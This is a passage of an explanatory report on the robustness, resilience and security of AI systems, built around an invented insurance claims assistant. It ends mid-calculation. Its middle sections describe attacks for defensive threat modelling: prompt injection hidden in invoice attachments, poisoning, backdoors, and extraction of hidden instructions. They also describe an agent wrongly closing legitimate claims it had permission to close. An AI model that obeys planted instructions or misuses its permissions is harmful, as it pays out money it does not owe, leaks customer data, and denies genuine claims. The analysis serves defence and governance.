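# Resilience and robustness of AI systems as shared work of governance teams and cyber security experts

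## What robustness, resilience and security mean for an AI system in use

An AI system needs robustness, resilience and security once people depend on it. Robustness is the ability to keep up performance when inputs or conditions change. Resilience is the ability to withstand a disruption, degrade safely and return to normal function. Security is the ability to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability against attack, and to recover from attack. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read what they have no right to read; integrity, that they cannot tamper with data or behaviour; and availability, that the service stays up for the people entitled to it. Security specialists and governance teams share the work. The specialists can measure much of a system's robustness, resilience and security. Governance teams, who set an organisation's rules for AI and report its risks to management,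 must make sure someone decides how much of each is enough.

### The model and the system around it

An invented example helps distinguish the terms. Its figures, here and later, are also invented. An insurer uses an AI claims assistant that reads customers' emails and attachments. The assistant handles 500 claims per working day, or 10,000 a month, and may pay up to 500 euros per claim without human involvement. The insurer buys the assistant's language model from a supplier.

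The language model is an AI model, a trained component that turns inputs into outputs. Given an email about a burst pipe, it returns text, such as a proposal to pay 320 euros, but it cannot make the payment on its own. The AI system is the model together with its data, software, tools and permissions, and the people who operate it. In the invented case, the system includes the program that extracts text from a photographed invoice, the customer database, the payment tool with its 500-euro limit, and the staff who take the difficult cases. Because this system acts through tools, it is also an AI agent. In *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft cybersecurity standard from the European standards bodies CEN/CENELEC, the model is likewise part of the system, alongside data processing and interfaces.

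Even if the supplier tests its model thoroughly and publishes excellent results, the insurer will not know whether its own extraction program loses a decimal point and turns 32.00 euros into 3,200. No test of the model can show whether 500 euros is a sensible limit, either. The EU's AI Act also distinguishes between the model and the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that once a company builds a model into a deployed system, the Act's focus shifts from protecting the model itself to how the system behaves when somebody interferes with it.

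### Three definitions

The AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a convenient starting point. NIST is revising it. In February 2026, the US Commerce Department was preparing "targeted modifications", and bankers' and software associations asked it to leave the core structure alone, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). The framework's definitions are in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which borrows much of its wording from TS 5723, a technical specification that sets out an international vocabulary, published as ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022).

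Both documents define robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". ISO/IEC took this definition from an older standard and replaced "any circumstances" with "a variety of circumstances". The new wording is better because no system performs equally well under all circumstances, and "a variety" at least leads the reader to ask which ones. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) splits that question in two: robustness *of what* (which part of the performance has to stay stable) and robustness *to what* (which changes it has to survive). The term means little unless both are specified. NIST also asks that a system in an unexpected setting behave in ways that keep harm to people small, which the borrowed definition doesn't include.

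The vocabulary has two entries for resilience. The entry marked "governance" defines it as the ability to anticipate a disruptive event, adapt to it, resist it or quickly recover from it. The entry marked "system" defines it as the capability to maintain functions and structure through internal and external change, and to degrade gracefully when necessary. Only the governance entry mentions recovery. NIST adapts the system entry, adds that the system should degrade "safely", and a few lines later describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. Its account therefore covers both graceful degradation and recovery, which suits a system in use because an assistant that stays degraded is of little help to the insurer.

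ISO/IEC defines security as resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts designed to cause harm or damage. NIST calls a system secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. Both definitions assume that someone is acting without authorisation. Availability, however, means only that authorised people can reach and use the service on demand, so it can also be lost without an attacker, for example when the supplier's data centre floods.

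### Where the terms overlap

NIST calls security and resilience "related but distinct", then says that security includes resilience, along with the means to avoid, protect against, respond to or recover from attacks. Taken literally, this is awkward because resilience also covers events that are not attacks, such as floods and failed updates. A workable reading is that a secure system must be able to recover from attacks, while recovery from accidents is part of resilience but not security. NIST adds that resilience "relates to robustness" and extends to unexpected or adversarial use of the model or data. Yet it lists robustness under "valid and reliable" and resilience under "secure and resilient". An organisation that assigns work by heading may well give robustness to its data scientists and resilience to its security staff, with no one checking where the two overlap.

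Other fields relate these terms in still other ways. In wireless networking, *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) treats robustness as one of four components of resilience, whereas *Resilient-native and Intelligent NextG Systems* (2025) treats it as a precursor to resilience and criticizes the confusion of the two. The second paper defines robustness as keeping performance steady under a limited, known range of stresses, and resilience as handling stresses that nobody identified in advance.

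Article 15 of the AI Act, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, uses "resilient" in two senses. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies, including those that come from interaction with people or other systems. Paragraph 5 requires them to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. If a garbled attachment makes the hypothetical claims assistant misread an amount, paragraph 4 is relevant, but if somebody prepared the attachment to cause that misreading, paragraph 5 is, although the two cases may look the same when they happen.

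Only the paragraph on faults contains the qualifier "as possible". *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes an earlier draft without it, in which systems "shall be resilient" as regards errors. The paragraph on attacks is qualified differently, since its technical solutions need only be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Paragraph 4 also says that backup or fail-safe plans may achieve robustness, whereas NIST's vocabulary would place a backup plan under resilience.

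Commentators interpret robustness and resilience differently. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that the robustness and cybersecurity requirements both demand resilience against performance disruptions. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) treats safe recovery from failure as part of the technical robustness requirement. *Regulating AI Agents*, in its discussion of misuse, reserves "robustness" for the ability to keep working as intended while people deliberately try to get around the safeguards, which a security specialist would call security. Even careful readings differ, so a supplier who promises a "robust and resilient" service commits to little until the contract names the disturbance and the performance that must survive it.

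Searching only for "AI" may now miss relevant documents. In November, NIST (2026) announced a draft on attacks against machine learning that uses the term "SI systems", for "super intelligence". Its intended readers include the people who govern such systems.

### Two simple measures

Robustness can take the form of a ratio. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, run a set of tasks under normal conditions, run the same tasks again under changed ones, and divide:

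robustness = performance under changed conditions ÷ performance under normal conditions

They cap the ratio at 1, so an agent that happens to do better under the change gets no extra credit. They calculate it separately for failing tools, altered data formats and reworded instructions, so each ratio measures robustness to one kind of change. They do not cover deliberate attacks.

Suppose the invented claims assistant decides 95 of 100 typed claims correctly, but only 76 when the same claims arrive as phone photographs of handwritten forms. Its robustness to that change is 76 ÷ 95, or 0.80. This ratio should be reported alongside the accuracy on typed claims, because an assistant that gets 50 of 100 right in both conditions would score 1 despite being too inaccurate to use.

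What counts as performance also matters, because a single accuracy figure treats all mistakes as equal. Suppose the assistant makes five errors per hundred on both typed and photographed claims, so that the ratio is again 1. The errors on typed claims might be wrongful refusals, which customers will probably complain about, while those on photographed claims might be overpayments, which probably nobody will mention. Tamponi and colleagues make the general point that some mistakes are worse than others. Their example is a video filter for children, which should block some harmless films rather than let a harmful one through.

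Resilience has to be measured over time. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, studied AI agents that recommend actions to power grid operators. In a simulated grid, they tampered with the measurements that reached the agent but not with the grid itself. Some of the tampering was random, as when a sensor fails, and some imitated an attacker. They then compared the agent's performance over time with that of an undisturbed agent in the same situation. The area between the two performance curves measures lost resilience, combining how far performance fell and how long it stayed down. They proposed this measure because, in their view, the AI Act offers no method for quantifying robustness and does not address resilience.

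An insurer has no undisrupted copy of its assistant to compare with, so it has to use an ordinary working day as the baseline. In the invented example, if the supplier's model is unreachable for half a day, the assistant falls 250 claims behind. If staff take over at 40 per cent of the usual pace, processing slows by 60 per cent instead of stopping, and the backlog is 150 claims. The staff procedure is a fallback, meaning a simpler system or human procedure that takes over when the AI system is off or limited.

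Depth and duration are still worth reporting separately. A 10 per cent loss over five working days has the same area as the half-day outage, 250 claims, but it may go unnoticed all week, whereas the outage sets off alarms within minutes.

The curve has to count claims decided *correctly*, because an attacker who gets the assistant to pay false claims at its usual speed causes no dip in a chart of claims processed. The insurer also needs to measure more than one duration. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls for test reports to include "time to safety" as well as recovery success. Somebody might switch off the insurer's payment tool after ten minutes, which would limit the losses, even if normal service took two days to return.

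### Robust without resilience, and the reverse

The two measures can come apart completely. Take two versions of the invented claims assistant.

The first version is robust but not resilient. The insurer has trained and tuned it on years of real correspondence, and its robustness ratio is close to 1 for typing errors, dialect, bad photographs and invoices from abroad. But everything goes through one model from one supplier, nobody has kept the previous configuration, and the staff who used to settle claims by hand have moved to other jobs. When the supplier withdraws the model version one morning, the insurer settles no small claims for three days.

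The second version handles standard forms well but little else. When a garage chain changes the layout of its invoices, the share of correct decisions drops by a third. A monitor detects unusual amounts within minutes and stops automatic payment for those invoices. Two claims handlers process them, an engineer adjusts the extraction program, and the service is back to normal by the next morning. This version is resilient but not very robust, and its recovery depends on the monitor detecting the problem and the handlers having time. It would probably fail if half the garages in the country changed their invoices in the same week.

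The first version is preferable if the insurer expects frequent small variations, and the second if it expects rare large disruptions.

*Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* distinguishes between normal, degraded and interrupted operation. A minimum level of performance separates a degraded system from an interrupted one. Engineers can tell the insurer at any moment whether its system is above or below that minimum, but not whether the minimum should be 40 or 70 per cent of claims.

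### Two professions

The governance team sets AI policy, keeps the inventory of AI systems, runs risk reviews and reports to management. Its members often come from risk, legal, compliance or data functions. At the insurer, they would usually know what the company owes its customers, which regulator will ask questions, and how much loss management is prepared to bear. They tend to lack a way to check technical claims. A compliance officer who is told that "the assistant cannot be manipulated through attachments" may be unable to find out whether that is true, or even to recognise that the claim is suspicious.

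Security specialists model threats, test and monitor systems, and respond to attacks, normally under a chief information security officer (CISO). They know how intruders get in, what the logs record and how to restore a service. Much of this knowledge also applies to AI. According to NIST's *AI Research* page, AI systems share some cybersecurity risks with other software. The page also says that existing frameworks and guidance do not comprehensively cover attacks such as evasion (inputs made to cause a mistake), model extraction (copying a model through its answers) or membership inference (working out whether somebody's record was in the training data). Even an experienced specialist can therefore be new to part of the problem. Specialists also tend to know less about how a wrong decision affects a customer, and they seldom have the authority to accept a loss for the company.

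A third person who matters is the system owner, the business manager accountable for what a particular AI system does. At the insurer, that would be the head of claims.

### Why the task is joint

A test result does not determine what is acceptable, and further testing would not settle whether the invented claims assistant's 0.80 is good enough. Tamponi and colleagues find that the law does not settle this either, since Article 15 contains no metrics or acceptability thresholds. They hold that the tolerable drop in performance depends on where the system works and what is at stake. NIST leaves both the choice of metrics and the "precise threshold values" to human judgment, and says that analysis can reveal trade-offs but not settle them. The draft standard from CEN/CENELEC starts from the premise that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, and if that is right, somebody has to accept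 the remaining risk.

A policy has the opposite weakness, because a board can approve "The assistant shall be robust to variation in customer documents" before anyone has tested the assistant on a photographed document. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), which deals with autonomous systems such as trains, requires someone to first define when robustness is needed and how much is enough. It also requires a team with expertise in safety, AI and the domain to approve any argument that a system does not need protection against crafted inputs.

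Neither the governance team nor the specialists can work out alone what the ratio of 0.80 means for the business. Suppose 3,000 of the insurer's 10,000 monthly claims arrive as photographs. At 76 per cent correct, the assistant gets 720 of them wrong; at the 95 per cent it reaches on typed claims, it would get 150 wrong. The ratio therefore corresponds to 570 additional wrong decisions a month. The specialists supply the percentages, the claims department supplies the number of photographs, and the governance team can present the 570 wrong decisions to management, which it could not usefully do with 0.80. A draft guide announced in NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) likewise recommends stating technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can weigh them against other risks.

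*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends that organisations set minimum acceptable results before test runs begin. For the insurer, this means that the head of claims and the governance team have to set a minimum score for photographed forms before they know how the assistant will perform. If they wait until they have seen the score of 0.80 and a launch date has been announced, they will be under some pressure to accept 0.80 as good enough.

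## How deployed AI systems fail, and how security specialists map the threats

A minimum score for photographed forms guards against only one kind of AI system failure. Other failures begin with a price rise, a supplier's update or an attachment prepared by an attacker, and the first person to notice is often outside both the security and governance teams. Before the two teams can decide what to test, they need to know which failures can happen by accident and which someone could cause on purpose. The hypothetical claims assistant can illustrate both.

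### Failures without an attacker

The simplest failure starts with an unfamiliar input. A customer has a car window repaired in Poland and submits an invoice for 400 złoty, a little under 100 euros. An assistant tuned almost entirely on euro invoices may propose paying 400 euros. Nothing crashes, and the amount is below the 500-euro limit, so the payment goes out. The overpaid customer may well keep quiet, so the first person to notice is probably a claims handler or auditor who happens to sample paid claims.

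Drift is a change over time in the inputs a system receives, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. If customers start insuring electric bicycles, new words appear in the claims, and a data scientist monitoring the inputs can see them. If plumbers raise their prices by a fifth, emails about burst pipes look the same, but a repair that used to cost 320 euros now costs 384. The claims department will probably hear about this from customers before any monitor detects it.

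In a feedback loop, a system's outputs become its inputs. Suppose the assistant looks up similar settled claims before it proposes an amount. If it approves a few inflated garage bills, those claims are added to the settled ones, and the next inflated bill looks normal in comparison. Anyone who checks the assistant against past settlements will find close agreement, because a growing share of those settlements are its own. An actuary who compares average payments with repair prices has the best chance of noticing the problem, perhaps months later.

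A supplier's unannounced model update changes the answers while the inputs stay the same. Suppose the old version passed 50 of each day's 500 claims to staff, and the new, more cautious one passes 150. No error message appears, and each referral looks reasonable on its own. The claims handlers notice by lunchtime because their queue has tripled, but they may assume it's just a busy day if nobody has told them that the model can change overnight.

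Technical staff are nearly always the first to notice an outage, since alarms go off when the model stops answering. But some of the damage happens during recovery. If the insurer's software repeats every request that got no reply, a payment that went through just before the connection broke may go through twice.

An agent can also misuse a permission it legitimately holds. Suppose a manager tells the assistant to close duplicate claims. After a pipe bursts in a block of flats, the assistant finds twelve claims from different households with the same address, date and cause, and closes eleven. The access log shows an authorised account performing a permitted action, so security monitoring raises no alarm and the affected households are the first to notice. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges and poisoned inputs as reasons why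 agents misuse legitimate tools. Only poisoned inputs require an attacker.

### Attacks

The NIST report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks on a model in training from attacks on a model in use. During training, an attacker might control some of the data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code. Once the model is in use, the attacker attacks through its inputs and learns from its answers.

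An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the system behaves very differently. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that a vision system misclassified as speed limit signs. A claimant might retouch a photograph of a scratched car door so that the assistant assesses the door as dented. The attack corrupts one decision without affecting the rest of the system, so security staff see little sign of it. A claims handler who looks at the photograph and sees only a scratch is more likely to catch it.

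In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data that a system learns from. CEN/CENELEC also include data that the system retrieves while in use, which matters to a company that buys its model rather than training one. Anyone who can get a few false claims settled can add them to the examples that the invented assistant looks up, and so deliberately steer the feedback loop described above. Crude poisoning lowers accuracy, which the data scientists may notice.

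A backdoor is harder to find. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later puts the same pattern into an input. The model behaves normally at all other times, so an ordinary accuracy test will miss the backdoor unless the test set contains the pattern. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters directly, for instance in the supply chain. The insurer's fraud investigators might be the first to suspect either attack, when they find that a cluster of odd payments has something in common.

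Prompt injection means planting instructions in a model's input to change its behaviour. An attacker can do this directly, for example by typing the instructions into a chat window, or indirectly, by placing them in a document, email or web page that the model reads. The indirect form is the main worry for the claims assistant because it reads emails and attachments. A dishonest garage can plant instructions in an invoice that an honest customer then forwards, and the assistant follows them instead of assessing the claim. The finance department or the fraud investigators will probably be the first to notice if the instructions ask for money, while specialists who monitor outgoing mail have the best chance of catching a request for another customer's records.

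Extraction attacks use a model's answers to learn about its training data or to copy the model. Vassilev and colleagues group these attacks under "privacy", where traditional security specialists would say "confidentiality". A lawyer on the governance team who reads "privacy attack" may therefore expect a leak of personal data when the attacker has copied a model.

The text of the insurer's instructions to the model is probably the easiest thing to extract. If the instructions state that invoices under 150 euros need no photograph, a claimant who finds this out can send a series of invoices for 149 euros. The claims department may notice these invoices before the specialists notice the questions the claimant used to extract the rule. The 2026 edition of a widely used risk list from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, recommends designing systems on the assumption that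 people can discover such hidden text, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the list by the security vendor Invicti.

Compromised components are parts that somebody tampered with before they reached the insurer, such as a model file, a software library or the program that extracts text from invoices. A malicious update to the extraction program could alter amounts or copy documents for every claim at once. The supplier or the insurer's security specialists usually learn of it first, because they follow vulnerability notices and track software versions.

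Some attackers try to drive up the cost of running a model by sending inputs that cost them almost nothing but make it compute for a long time. Invicti points out that limiting the number of requests is no longer enough. A single request can contain an enormous attachment. Anyone who monitors the supplier's invoices or the processing times would notice such an attack.

### Why language models follow planted instructions

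The insurer's software builds one text for every claim from the insurer's instructions, the customer's email, the words in the attachment and perhaps some details from the database. The model receives this text as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and continues it. It has no boundary between commands and input. Cyron Intel's *The OWASP LLM Top 10, Explained* contrasts this with a parameterised database query, in which the database receives the command and the user's input separately, so nothing in the input can become a command.

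Cyron Intel's further claim that every part of the sequence has "equal standing" is slightly overstated. Suppliers train their models to prioritise the operator's instructions, and the software can label the customer's text as untrusted. But this priority is only a learned tendency that a cleverly worded attachment can sometimes overcome, whereas a database enforces its separation of instructions from data every time.

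The insurer also can't simply remove everything that looks like an instruction, because the assistant must understand requests such as "Please pay the money into my new account" to do its work. That request may come from a customer or a thief, and the assistant often can't tell from the wording alone who wrote it and whether that person has the right to make it.

Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that some cryptography has, and that most protections are used because they appear to work in practice. New attack techniques may defeat these protections. Anyone who promises that attachments cannot manipulate the assistant should therefore have to explain how they know.

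### Tools and permissions decide how bad it gets

With the same model and the same planted instruction, the harm depends on what the insurer has connected to the model. If the assistant can only write summaries for staff, the worst result is a misleading summary. If it can also look up customer records, it may put private details into a summary where they do not belong. If it can send replies as well, those details can leave the company, and if it can make payments, the instruction could trigger a payment.

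Microsoft similarly describes the failures of AI agents as bad outcomes rather than "bad output". It says many of the risks arise when an agent can mistake untrusted content for an instruction, chain tools together and act with a delegated identity. *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, notes that agents may be valuable targets for an intruder because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

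A limit on each action can make a system seem safer than it is. The invented assistant can pay out no more than 500 euros per claim, but if nothing else stops it, it can pay 500 such claims in a working day, a total of 250,000 euros. A threat model should include both figures, because an attacker with a reusable trick would be interested in the daily total.

### Three catalogues

The report by Vassilev and colleagues is most useful as a vocabulary for possible attacks, so teams don't have to list them from scratch. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and gives each class an identifier. Indirect prompt injection appears in the index under availability, integrity and privacy, so a team that files it under only one of these will overlook some of its effects. Anyone copying the identifiers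 should know that the report's status page notes an error on page x, where the index begins.

In this literature, "robustness" often means the ability to withstand attacks. The report does not cover conventional attacks, such as those on the platforms that run the AI, which are listed in older catalogues.

MITRE's ATLAS describes what attackers do, step by step. Edition 2026.07 has 16 tactics, which are the attacker's intermediate aims, from reconnaissance through initial access to impact. Each tactic groups the techniques for achieving that aim. MITRE grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, where "realized" means that attackers have used it in real incidents. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, explain that a filter lets users separate emerging threats from mature ones. They also report more than 45 new techniques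 and sub-techniques from the latest phase of the work, and a move to monthly releases. Because each edition will soon be out of date, a threat model based on ATLAS should state which one it uses.

According to the catalogue's description of impact, business processes can look fine after an attacker has altered them, which matters for the insurer. MITRE keeps a separate catalogue, ATT&CK, for conventional intrusions, and many ATLAS entries refer to it. The boundary between the two is becoming less clear because the October 2026 release of ATT&CK adds AI-focused techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

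OWASP's lists help teams set priorities. OWASP (2026) announced a new Top 10 for applications built on large language models. Its top three risks are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a system more power to act than its task requires. Excessive agency was sixth in the previous edition. A separate list for agents, which OWASP (2025) released in December, includes goal hijacking, tool misuse and abuse of identity and privileges. According to Invicti, OWASP intends the first list for models used as a component of an application and the second for models that act. The claims assistant fits both descriptions, so the insurer needs both lists. An appendix to the 2026 edition maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, which saves governance teams much of the cross-referencing.

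The 2026 ranking is the first for which OWASP has used incident data. According to Invicti, the data cover 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The data count for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners counts for the rest. On the incident data alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners still voted it first for the third year in a row.

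OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect", in which security teams work so hard on prompt injection that few successful attacks reach the databases. That may be right, but the low count could have other causes. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in widely used products, and an insurer that lost 2,000 euros after someone gave its private assistant a doctored invoice would have little reason to file an entry. Practitioners may also be overestimating the danger. The count doesn't show which explanation is right, so the insurer would be unwise to treat it as a measure of its own risk.

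### A threat model of the claims assistant

A threat model is a written account of what needs protection, who might attack it, how, and with what effect. Security specialists usually lead the work, but they need help from someone in the claims department because processes tend to differ from their official descriptions.

Security specialists begin with the assets. These include the insurer's money and its customers' records, along with less obvious ones: the store of settled claims, the model's instructions, the password or key the assistant uses to access the payment tool, and the ability to settle claims at all. The claims department might add something a specialist would not think of, such as the two days each month when a backlog does the most damage.

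Next they draw the data flows. An email arrives at the mail server, and a program extracts the text from its attachments. The insurer's software combines this text with the instructions, the customer's record and several similar settled claims, and sends everything to the supplier's model. The model returns a proposal. Depending on the amount and the type of claim, the software passes it to the payment tool or to a claims handler, and the assistant writes a reply to the customer.

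On this drawing, the specialists mark every point where untrusted content enters. They start with the email and its attachments, including details such as file names. They also mark updates from the model's supplier and from the maker of the extraction program, which come from outside. The customer database is easy to miss, but they mark it too. It is inside the company and may be very secure, but its notes field contains sentences that customers wrote, and the settled claims contain old attachments. Invicti points out that an injection in stored material doesn't expire with the session and can affect every later task that reads from the same store.

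Then they describe the attackers. One might want money, another might want a former spouse's medical invoices, and a third might want to stop the service. An attacker's knowledge matters as much as the goal. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack "white-box" when the attacker knows everything about the system and "black-box" when the attacker knows little or nothing and works through the interfaces that ordinary users have. A former employee who remembers the model's instructions would fall between the two. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical. They also list six capabilities that attackers on predictive AI may have. Every policyholder at the insurer has two of these without breaking in: control over some of the inputs, and the ability to submit queries and see the answers. A policyholder can therefore use each 20-euro claim to test how the system responds.

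With the entry points and attackers on paper, the specialists trace routes from an entry point to a harm. They should write down each step, since a route that breaks at any step does no damage. For the invented assistant, they might arrive at this table:

| Rank | Route | What the attacker needs | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions in an attachment → model proposes payment → payment tool pays | An email account and a policy | Up to 500 euros per claim, many times over |
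| 2 | Instructions in an attachment → model looks up another customer → reply goes to the attacker | An email account and a policy | Private records leave the company |
| 3 | Malicious update to the extraction program → altered amounts or copied documents | Control over a software maker's release | Every claim until somebody notices |
| 4 | False claims settled → stored as examples → later proposals too high | Patience and several successful claims | A slow rise in overpayments |
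| 5 | Very large attachments → long computation → delays | An email account | Higher costs and a backlog |

Some attack routes share a step. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE's researchers analysed incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. They matched the incidents to ATLAS techniques, drew the flow of the attacks and looked for choke points, the techniques that attackers relied on. In the insurer's table, the first two routes both pass through the attachment and the model before they diverge. A safeguard at the payment tool would stop the first route but not the second. Since no one can guarantee that the model will resist an attack, the insurer has to consider where each route leads after the model.

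The last step is to rank the routes. The specialists can't do this alone, because it requires deciding which harm is worse, and technical evidence won't settle that. They can judge how easy a route is and use MITRE's grades as evidence of whether attackers already take it. They might put the payment route first because it brings a direct profit and needs no special access. If one prepared attachment works 40 times at 500 euros before anyone notices, the insurer loses 20,000 euros. The data protection officer could reasonably argue that the second route belongs first, because the company can absorb 20,000 euros and may even recover some of it, whereas nobody can take back a customer's medical invoice once a stranger has read it.

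### What each team's map leaves out

The table leaves out the eleven households whose claims the assistant closed because a threat model starts from an attacker, and that case had none. The reference works have the same limit. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws such as inaccuracy when no attacker is involved. CEN/CENELEC define cybersecurity for AI systems in terms of malicious third parties, and they state that their draft standard does not replace requirements for data governance, human oversight or the protection of fundamental rights. A team could therefore follow both documents fully without considering what happens to a customer whose genuine claim the assistant refuses.

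OWASP's incident data suggest that this gap is large. The list's entry on misinformation covers confident wrong answers, including those that occur without an attacker. Practitioners voted it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, the widest difference on the list according to Invicti. Its final rank was seventh. In Invicti's example, a developer's assistant reports a critical flaw that does not exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. When a model's answer goes straight to a tool, as it does at the invented insurer, a wrong answer becomes a payment or a refusal before anyone reads it. The figures cover a limited set of public incidents and measure how often something went wrong, not how much damage it did. Still, they are evidence that security practitioners give too little attention to ordinary errors.

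A governance team's impact assessment misses different things. It typically covers whom the system affects, what personal data it uses, which decisions it makes and how people can appeal. For the claims assistant, a careful assessor would find the closed claims, or at least see that they were possible, and would ask whether handwritten forms put older customers at a disadvantage. The same assessor would probably describe the attachments as "documents supplied by the customer, may contain health data" and add a retention period. That description is correct, but it treats an attachment only as something to protect, when an attacker could also use it to get into the system. The assessment would list the 500-euro limit as a safeguard without mentioning 250,000 euros a day. And an assessor who reads that the assistant "can access customer records" and "replies to customers by email" may not see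 that the combination could let customer data leave the company.

### One record for both teams

A single record with one entry per harm works better than separate documents that the two teams compare occasionally, because the harm is the part both professions recognise. Customers waiting for their money are affected in the same way whether the cause is a bad update or an attack, and on the first morning nobody may know which it is. The draft CEN/CENELEC standard allows this approach, since it sets up no separate risk management system and offers its methods for use within the general one.

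In the invented case, the first three entries might look like this:

| Harm | Causes without an attacker | Routes of attack | Likely first sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer pays money it does not owe | Foreign currency read as euros; payment repeated after an outage | Instructions in an attachment; retouched photograph; false claims stored as examples | Finance sees average payments rise |
| A customer does not receive money that is due | Genuine claims closed as duplicates; prices drift upwards; a model update sends too many claims to staff | Very large attachments that delay everyone; malicious update that alters amounts | Claims department receives complaints |
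| A customer's data reaches somebody else | Reply goes to another customer with the same name | Instructions in an attachment; malicious update that copies documents | The recipient writes in, or specialists see unusual outgoing mail |

Each entry also needs to list the permissions involved, the existing safeguards, the system owner and the next review date. The specialists fill in the routes of attack and cite the edition of the catalogue they used. The governance team describes who is harmed, how badly, and whether the harm is reversible. The claims department corrects both teams' work because it knows, for example, that two customers with the same name turn up every week.

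Whoever changes the system should reopen the record and use its entries to find what the change affects. If the insurer raises the payment limit to 1,000 euros, the largest possible daily loss in the first entry rises from 250,000 to 500,000 euros, and the third entry stays the same. If the assistant gains access to medical reports, the risk in the third entry becomes much more serious, even though the model is the same and there is no new attacker.

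## Testing whether a system holds up under ordinary change

Many of the harms in the shared record can happen without an attacker, for example when the claims assistant misreads a currency. Testers can study such causes by changing one condition, keeping the rest the same and counting how many more decisions go wrong. Deliberate attacks need different tests, because an attacker searches for whichever change does the most damage.

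### Choosing what to vary

ISO/IEC 24029-3, an international standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, has reached the final-draft stage, according to ISO/IEC's project page. An earlier draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) calls for a description of the domain, meaning the range of inputs the system is supposed to handle.

Testers can find the relevant conditions by dividing up the intended use or by examining failures in real claims. For the invented insurer, the first approach gives types of document, languages, customer groups and kinds of damage. The second may turn up conditions nobody would have listed, such as invoices photographed through a plastic folder. The draft recommends the first approach at the outset and adds the second during development.

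For input quality, testers can borrow the ten capture scenarios in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), which include a clean flatbed scan, a worn photocopy and a phone photograph in low light. Language is less straightforward because some of it lies outside the domain the system was built for. In ISO/IEC's example, a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany has to work despite background noise, but Austrian German is outside its domain. Testers may still measure how well it handles Austrian German so that users know what to expect. The insurer is in a similar position with foreign repair invoices, which customers will send whether or not the assistant was designed for them.

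Choosing which customer groups and rare cases to test takes someone who knows the business. Older customers may send more handwritten forms, for example, and a storm may bring a month's worth of roof claims in two days. The tests should also cover different software versions.

The draft standard requires testers to examine each condition separately where possible, and then in "meaningful combinations". Someone has to decide which combinations are meaningful. Five document qualities, four languages and six kinds of claim make 120 combinations, and testing each with 200 claims would require 24,000 test claims.

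A fair comparison also needs the same claims under both conditions. If the insurer compares last month's scans with last month's photographs, the photographed claims may include more roadside accidents, which could be harder to assess in either format. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test collection for software that extracts data from business documents, avoids this problem by including 38 documents in both clean and degraded form. The expected answers are identical, so any difference in the score comes from the image.

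Such differences can be large. In *DocPTBench*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated a photograph of each of 981 digital documents and took 400 real photographs of 100 of them under four difficult conditions. They scored AI models by edit distance, roughly the share of the output that someone would have to correct. On photographs, this error score rose by an average of 18 percentage points for general-purpose models and 25 for specialised document readers. The score for one specialised reader, PaddleOCR-VL, rose from 10.5 to 37.5 on English documents, but only to 15.9 when software straightened the pages first. Newer models may do better, but the improvement from straightening suggests that the insurer could avoid much of the loss of accuracy without changing its language model.

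The failure may come from the program that extracts text for the language model rather than from the model itself. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers turned clean documents into coarse grey images with a stamp across the page. They kept the same language model and extracted the text with Tesseract, a common text-reading program. The answer score fell from 0.825 to 0.244 because Tesseract garbled the text before the model received it. The insurer therefore has to test the assistant together with its extraction program.

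### What the average hides

Take a new set of invented figures. The insurer has improved its extraction program, and the assistant now decides 97 per cent of scanned claims correctly and 91 per cent of claims that arrive as phone photographs. Photographs make up 20 per cent of all claims, so overall accuracy is:

0.80 × 97% + 0.20 × 91% = 95.8%

Then the insurer releases an app with a camera button, and photographs rise to 40 per cent of claims:

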